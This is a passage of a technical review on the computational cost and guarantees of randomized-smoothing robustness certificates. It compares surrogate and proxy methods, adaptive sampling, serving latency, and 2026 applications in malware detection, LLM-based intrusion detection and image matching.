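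The gap of at most 0.84 points applies when both methods have an allowed failure rate α of 25%, which is 250 times the conventional 0.1%. Such a high rate makes a surrogate look better relative to sampling. With 10,000 samples and p_A near one half, tightening α from 25% to 0.1% lowers the Clopper-Pearson bound by only about 0.012. But a surrogate's offset must then cover its rarer and larger mistakes. With 1,000 calibration images, a 25% rate uses the 752nd smallest difference, a 1% rate uses the 992nd, and a 0.1% rate is impossible.

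RRISE subtracts the same offset δ for every image, which also limits the radius. Even if the surrogate gives its top class a probability of 1, the radius is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), which is 1.28σ for δ = 0.1 and 0.52σ for δ = 0.3. The evaluation only considered radii up to 0.7σ on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.875σ on the other two data sets. The final results also included the calibration images, a tenth of each test set, but this probably matters little because only one number was fitted to them.

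Park and colleagues also added their calibration to the surrogate of Bhardwaj and colleagues. The calibrated surrogate correctly certified 72.79% of the images on CIFAR-10, more than RRISE, but 17.76% on CIFAR-100, about half as many as RRISE, and 22.37% on Tiny ImageNet. Park and colleagues attribute the failures on the harder data sets to the Jensen-Shannon loss. However, the surrogate also started from random weights, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

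#### When the training cost is recovered

RRISE must answer about as many queries as there are training images before it saves enough computation to offset its preparation. For CIFAR-10, preparing the targets takes 50,000 × 10,000 forward passes, and each later query saves almost 10,000. Park and colleagues report that RRISE's total computation matches that of fixed sampling after about 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 on FashionMNIST and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Changing the base classifier or σ requires new targets, whose preparation must be offset again.

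### What an average failure rate permits

A marginal guarantee limits the failure rate over all inputs, so it can hold even when every certificate for a rare kind of input is false. For example, if a system certifies 100,000 images of road signs and 1,000 of them show a rare warning sign, a surrogate's certificates could be false for those 1,000 and true for the rest. The failure rate over all inputs would then be 1%, which satisfies a marginal guarantee of 1%.

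This is incompatible with a per-input guarantee. With α = 0.01, sampling falsely certifies each image of the rare sign with probability at most 1%, so at most ten of the 1,000 would be falsely certified on average. Repeating the test with new noise would usually expose one of these errors. Repeating a surrogate's prediction gives the same false certificate every time because the surrogate has no randomness at query time.

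At the 25% failure rate in the RRISE comparison, every certificate for two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes could be false. Calibrating each class separately would prevent this but takes more data. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 calibration images per class, but 1,000 randomly drawn road signs would include only about ten of the rare sign. Even with separate calibration, the failures could be concentrated in a smaller group, such as signs photographed at night.

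Another problem with RRISE is that its guarantee does not cover inputs that an attacker has altered. The guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration images, but an attacker chooses a perturbation to produce an unusual result. The surrogate is an ordinary network without smoothing, so a small change to the image may make it assign a high probability to the wrong class. With ordinary sampling, the error rate α applies to any image, altered or not. Park and colleagues mention changes in the input distribution as a limitation.

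### Proxy certificates that allow for an attacker

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also gives a marginal guarantee, but for attacked inputs. It replaces the compute-intensive certificate with a proxy, a rule that approves or rejects an input at a chosen radius r. For example, the proxy can run the classifier on one noisy copy of the input and approve if the highest class score exceeds a cutoff λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an input whose prediction the attacker has changed. The method guarantees that this happens for at most a share α of future inputs, for any perturbation within r.

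Only the original input has to come from the same source as the calibration images. The attacker may know the network but must choose the perturbation before the system draws its noise. As with RRISE, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and inputs. The rate may exceed α for a particular calibration set, and the guarantee sets no limit for any single input or class.

An attacker cannot change the prediction on an image that the sampling certificate covers, so the proxy can wrongly approve only images without a certificate. In the main variant of the calibration, the developer computes this computationally heavy certificate once for each calibration image. The developer then raises λ until the proxy approves few of the images without one.

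The attacker can also raise the proxy's error rate by shifting the image. The smoothing theorem limits this effect, because the proxy sees a noisy copy. In the simplest form of calibration, the error rate on unaltered images has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this rate is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, 0.41% for 0.5 and 0.013% for 1.0. The calibration formula counts the new input as one extra error, so with n images the rate it gives cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). A radius of 0.14 therefore needs at least 36 calibration images, while a radius of 1.0 needs about 7,500. This helps explain why the proxy works best at small radii.

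The paper's main test used ImageNet with these settings and r = 0.14. Ordinary smoothing drew 50 samples to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it.

| Method | Images certified | Forward passes, including choosing the class | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 | |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 | 39.2-fold |
| Proxy, then sampling if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 | 2.41-fold |

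Excluding the 50 passes used to choose the class, the proxy alone needs one pass instead of 1,950. Both versions had an error rate of 2.29%, below the allowed 5%. Sampling after a rejection recovers the certificates that the proxy misses, but the combined method still has only a marginal guarantee because it accepts the proxy's approvals without sampling.

### Comparisons with adaptive sampling

Three of these methods were tested only against fixed budgets. Ugare and colleagues compared theirs with recertifying the modified network from scratch, Bhardwaj and colleagues with 100 and 100,000 samples, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* with 2,000. An adaptive test might change the last comparison considerably. At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an input needs a p_A of only 0.61 to be certified. With α = 0.001, Wald's formula gives a lowest possible average of about 22 samples for an input with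 p_A = 0.95 and about 390 for one with p_A = 0.7. A confidence sequence might therefore match or exceed the combined method's 2.41-fold saving while keeping a per-input guarantee.

The server evaluation of LBS did include adaptive methods. The next table gives results at σ = 0.5, where every method except LBS used noisy training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, seconds per image | CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | ImageNet, seconds per image | ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
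|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 9.8 | 41.4% | 123.5 | 45.4% |
| Input-Specific Sampling | 6.6 | 39.3% | 109.9 | 41.0% |
| Betting sequence | 1.2 | 40.9% | 24.9 | 45.6% |
| LBS | 0.7 | 81.1% | 10.8 | 58.2% |

LBS was 14 times as fast as a fixed budget on CIFAR-10 but less than twice as fast as betting, whose certificates have a per-input guarantee. The Raspberry Pi and Jetson tests compared LBS only with fixed sampling, so the 494-fold figure does not show how LBS would compare with a confidence sequence on the same device.

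Park and colleagues compared RRISE with two adaptive rules, but neither is a confidence sequence. One sets a budget from a pilot batch, much as Chen and colleagues do. The other, which they describe as inspired by Voráček, draws samples in blocks of 1,000 and stops when a normal approximation predicts that the radius would grow by less than 1%. Both then apply an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, even though earlier results determined how many samples were drawn.

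On CIFAR-10 these rules used 5,883 and 7,281 samples per image, and Park and colleagues report that RRISE breaks even with them after about 210,000 and 180,000 queries. Their own formula gives only about 90,000 and 73,000. RRISE would take longer to break even with a test of a single target radius. If a confidence sequence takes about 2,000 samples per image, as in several of Voráček's CIFAR-10 tests, RRISE would need roughly 265,000 queries.

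## What sampling costs in a running system

On graphics cards and servers, a certificate from 100,000 noisy samples takes between about ten seconds and two minutes. Cohen and colleagues (2019) needed about 110 seconds for one ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Timings from 2021 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images are about 15 to 30 seconds, with the higher figure coming from Horváth and colleagues' test on 500 images. A fixed budget still took about two minutes per ImageNet image in the 2026 server tests of Laplace-Bridged Smoothing.

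At 2019 speeds, certifying a million ImageNet images would take one GPU about three and a half years. Adaptive sampling shortens this, but the time saved also depends on how the system batches the samples and orders the queries.

### Fewer samples do not save time in proportion

Voráček timed his CIFAR-10 comparison in 2024 as well as counting samples. The table shows eight of the cases.

| Setting | Radius | CERTIFYADP, seconds per image | Betting, seconds per image | Reduction in samples | Reduction in time |
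|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, first network | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 3.7-fold | 2.6-fold |
| | 1.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| | 2 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| ℓ1, first network | 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| ℓ1, retrained | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.3-fold | 2.0-fold |
| | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.2-fold | none |
| | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

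(For the first ℓ1 network at radius 0.5, the paper prints 0.19 seconds for betting. This is probably a misprint for 0.019, because the union-bound sequence took 0.016 seconds with slightly more samples.)

In most rows, CERTIFYADP took about 65 microseconds per sample and betting took about 78. Betting therefore has to use roughly a sixth fewer samples before it saves time. On the retrained ℓ1 network at radius 1, it used 15% fewer samples and was no faster. Voráček does not name the hardware, so these timings are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting speed on another system.

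Deciding when to stop probably explains little of the difference, because the program can compute the stopping thresholds in advance. Batching is a more likely cause. A graphics card runs the network on many inputs at once, and a small batch can take almost as long as a full one. Voráček used batches of 100, which suit CERTIFYADP because all its stage sizes are multiples of 100. The betting sequence may need only 55 samples, so if the whole batch consists of noisy copies of one image, the other 45 are wasted.

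He therefore mixed copies of different images in each batch. His scheduler chooses the undecided images with the fewest samples so far, so an image that is nearly settled doesn't take up a whole batch. But the system has to collect each batch's results before choosing the next images, and keep track of which result belongs to which image. These steps may account for the extra time per sample, though Voráček gives no breakdown.

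Mixed batches also need a supply of undecided images, which is always available when certifying a test set. A server that receives a single query while idle has no other images to add to the batch, so it would either run a full batch for that query or leave part of the card unused.

### The slowest queries

Adaptive tests also make the time per query uneven. In the CIFAR-10 test where CERTIFYADP used 20 times fewer samples than a fixed budget, the fixed-budget run took about 0.3 milliseconds per sample, or 30 seconds per image. At that speed, CERTIFYADP took a mean of 1.4 seconds per image. Three quarters of the images took about 0.06 seconds each, but the 3% that reached the last stage took about 39 seconds each, longer than with the fixed budget.

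These few images can delay all the others. Suppose queries arrive at random, one every two seconds on average, and one card handles them in order. The card would be busy only about 70% of the time, but the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of around 40 seconds before the card starts on a query.

Voráček's scheduler would avoid most of this delay, because a new image has the fewest samples and goes first. Hard images would wait instead, and on a busy server new arrivals could keep going ahead of them for a long time. Several cards can also share the samples for one image, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

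A lower cap on the number of samples shortens the longest waits but causes more abstentions. If the CIFAR-10 test stopped after its third stage, no image would use more than 11,200 samples, which take about 3.3 seconds. The average wait in the queue would fall from about 40 seconds to 0.3 seconds. The 3% of images still undecided would get no certificate, so certified accuracy would drop from 60.0% to about 57% at worst. This would be a good trade for many services. The same cap could be much more damaging at large radii because at 3.5σ, for example, only the last stage can certify anything.

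#### Raising the cost on purpose

An attacker could exploit this unevenness by sending inputs near the threshold, though this is an inference from how the tests work, not a measured attack. The probability of a class under Gaussian noise changes continuously as the image changes. If an attacker gradually blends an image that the system certifies into an image of another class, the probability of the first class has to cross the threshold at some point. The attacker doesn't need to find that point exactly, because CERTIFYADP also draws its last batch for inputs slightly above or below the threshold. The attacker could even use the response time to judge how close an input is to the threshold.

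Each such query would use 131,200 samples, 27 times the average in the CIFAR-10 test. In the example with one query every two seconds, the card could no longer keep up if about 2% of queries were like this. A fixed budget avoids this weakness because every query takes the same time. An adaptive system would need a cap, a limit on the computation each user can request, or a scheduler that puts long-running queries last.

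### Predicting, certifying each query, and certifying before release

Many services need only the smoothed classifier's answer, not a radius. PREDICT with 100 samples would take about 0.11 seconds per ImageNet image at the 2019 speed, or about 31 hours for a million images. A sequential test can use even fewer samples. With two classes and α = 0.001, the betting sequence can identify the more likely class after 13 samples if all 13 receive the same label.

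Adaptive tests are most useful in a running system because certifying each query requires more samples. Methods that train a surrogate avoid most of this sampling, but RRISE must handle about as many queries as there were training images before it saves as much computation as its preparation used.

A developer can instead certify a test set once before release. With a fixed budget, 500 ImageNet images take about 15 hours on the 2019 card, but nobody is waiting for an individual result. This gives an estimate of certified accuracy with a margin of error of about four percentage points, but it doesn't certify any later input. The estimate is for the smoothed classifier, so it applies only if the released system still adds noise and takes a vote for each query, rather than running the base classifier once on the clean image to save time.

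### False certificates over a million queries

With α = 0.001, a service that runs the certification procedure on a million queries can expect up to 1,000 false certificates. That limit stays the same even if few of the queries receive a certificate.

For a fixed target radius, the actual number of false certificates should be much lower on ordinary traffic, because almost all the risk comes from inputs just below the threshold. An attacker who keeps sending slightly different versions of such an input could expect a false certificate about once in every 1,000 attempts.

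A service can choose α for its total traffic instead. Setting α to one in a billion per query keeps the probability of any false certificate in a million queries to at most 0.001. This roughly triples the minimum number of samples. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. For most services, these would be modest drawbacks compared with the benefit of a guarantee that covers the whole workload.

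### Applications in 2026

Three applications from 2026 show how much the computation required for sampling varies with the base classifier. All three are research evaluations on benchmark data, and none reports use in production.

#### Malware detection

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 detectors that inspect Windows programs without running them. Eight use randomized smoothing. They make 100 copies of a program, delete or mask random bytes in each, run the detector on every copy and take a majority vote. Ponte and colleagues measured running time on a CPU, an Intel i9-14900KF, because many computers that need malware detection have no powerful graphics card.

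The eight smoothed detectors were the slowest of the 30, with speed scores that correspond to about 1.7 to 4.6 seconds per program. BBDnn took about 0.02 seconds without smoothing and 3.0 seconds with random-deletion smoothing. The smoothed version ranked 22nd overall but would have ranked 4th if speed had not counted.

These times cover only prediction. Ponte and colleagues left out certification with the deletion method because of the computation required, which they estimate at about 4,000 copies per program. At the measured speeds, that many copies would take between one and two minutes.

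The vote itself could be much faster. There are only two classes, so the 13-sample rule applies whenever the first 13 copies agree, and the smoothed BBDnn would then take about 0.4 seconds instead of 3.0. However, the benchmark weakens the case for smoothing, because BBDnn had a robustness score of 0.79 without smoothing and 0.61 with random deletion. The strongest attacks insert large amounts of content from harmless programs, far more than such certificates usually cover. Ponte and colleagues tested the smoothed detectors on programs altered to fool other detectors, rather than attacking them directly, which would also have taken too much computation.

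Some detectors in the benchmark avoid random sampling by splitting each program into a fixed set of pieces and taking a vote over them. The fastest took about 0.01 seconds, less than the same networks took to process a whole program.

#### Network intrusion detection

Each sample takes far more computation when the base classifier is a language model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) tested two eight-billion-parameter models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The system turns measurements of a network connection, such as packet counts and port numbers, into text, and the model classifies the connection as normal or as a specific kind of attack. Li adds noise only to the measurements that an attacker can set directly, so the certificate covers only changes to those.

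Certification used 20 pilot samples and 200 further samples per connection. On one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, certifying 120 to 168 connections at three noise levels took one to two hours for each model and data set. If all of that time went to certification, each certificate took about 7 to 20 seconds. Li concludes that 200 forward passes per query rule out real-time use.

With σ = 0.25, between 68% and 100% of the connections in two data sets were classified correctly and certified at a radius of 0.05. In a more demanding test, the attacker can change every controllable measurement by up to 0.05 at once. Covering these changes requires a radius of 0.187 on one data set and 0.25 on the other, and between 55% and 100% of the connections were certified at those radii.

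The small budget of 200 samples caused some abstentions. For Qwen3-8B on one data set, raising it to 1,000 lowered the abstention rate from 23.1% to 17.5%. But certified accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, because most of the connections that no longer ended in abstention were misclassified or had a radius below 0.05. Across all six combinations of model and data set, the larger budget raised certified accuracy by at most 4.1 points. Adding more noisy examples to the training data had a much larger effect, raising certified accuracy on a third data set from 4% to 76% for one model and from 10% to 69% for the other.

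Li did not test adaptive sampling, but it should work well here. For three of the four combinations on the first two data sets, the median certified radius is the largest that 200 samples can give, so all 200 samples agreed for at least half of the certified connections. The betting sequence could certify a radius of 0.187 after fewer than 40 agreeing samples, which fit in one of Li's batches of 64.

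In a separate experiment, Li took a majority vote over only 20 noisy samples, without computing a certificate. Attacks designed against a different classifier succeeded on 8.6% of the connections classified correctly before the attack in one data set, and on at most 1.6% in the other. Voting over 20 samples would take about a tenth of the time, but the results apply only to the attacks tested.

#### Recognising known images

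In *Double Down on Defense*, a system called DualShield compares a noisy copy of an uploaded image with a noisy copy of a stored one in each sample. It uses 100 samples to choose between "match" and "no match" and another 5,000 to certify the decision. It also alters each image slightly before publication so that later copies are easier to recognise. Averaged over eight hashing methods and three attack strengths, the success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. The paper gives no running times in its main results and leaves reducing the computation to future work.

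The mean certified radius was 0.2993 for seven of the eight methods and 0.2987 for the other. With σ = 0.10 and α = 0.001, 0.2993 is the largest radius that 5,000 samples can certify, so the figure reflects the sample budget and is of little use for comparing the methods. If a radius of 0.2 were enough, the betting sequence could certify such a pair after about 460 samples, less than a tenth of the 5,000.

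The tests used pairs of images known to match, while a platform would need to compare each upload with its whole collection. The error allowance of 0.001 applies to each pair, so the risk of error adds up over the many comparisons for a single upload. A platform might first use the ordinary hash to pick a few candidates, but the certificate would not cover that step, and an attacker could try to keep the matching image from being picked.

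### What a certificate leaves uncovered

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They mainly object that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but doesn't show whether the current answer is right. A system can certify an image that an attacker has already altered, and the certified radius then applies to the wrong answer. Their extreme example is a useless classifier that gives every input the same class with a probability of 0.75 and still certifies every input.

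C-PDQ, one of the hashing methods, comes close to this example. In the tested configuration, it matched every pair of unrelated images, but its mean certified radius with DualShield was still 0.2993, as large as any other method's.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that a system can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate, but a certificate is also reliable information if the size of the attack has a known limit. Suppose a system certifies a received image at radius 0.5, and the attacker can have changed it by at most 0.3. The original image then lies within the certified radius, so the smoothed classifier gives both images the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error.

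In practice, the size of an attack is rarely known, and it may be much larger than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of an image. Even routine rounding can exceed a small radius. DualShield works with images of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, with values between 0 and 1. Rounding each value to one of the usual 256 levels typically moves such an image by about 1.0, more than three times the certified radius. The attacks in that evaluation moved images by 40 to 180. DualShield's resistance to them is an experimental result, since the certificate does not cover changes that large.

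Certificates can also help an attacker by showing where not to search, since no input within the radius changes the answer. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This protects the system only if its network is secret, because anyone with a copy can draw the noisy samples and compute the radius themselves.
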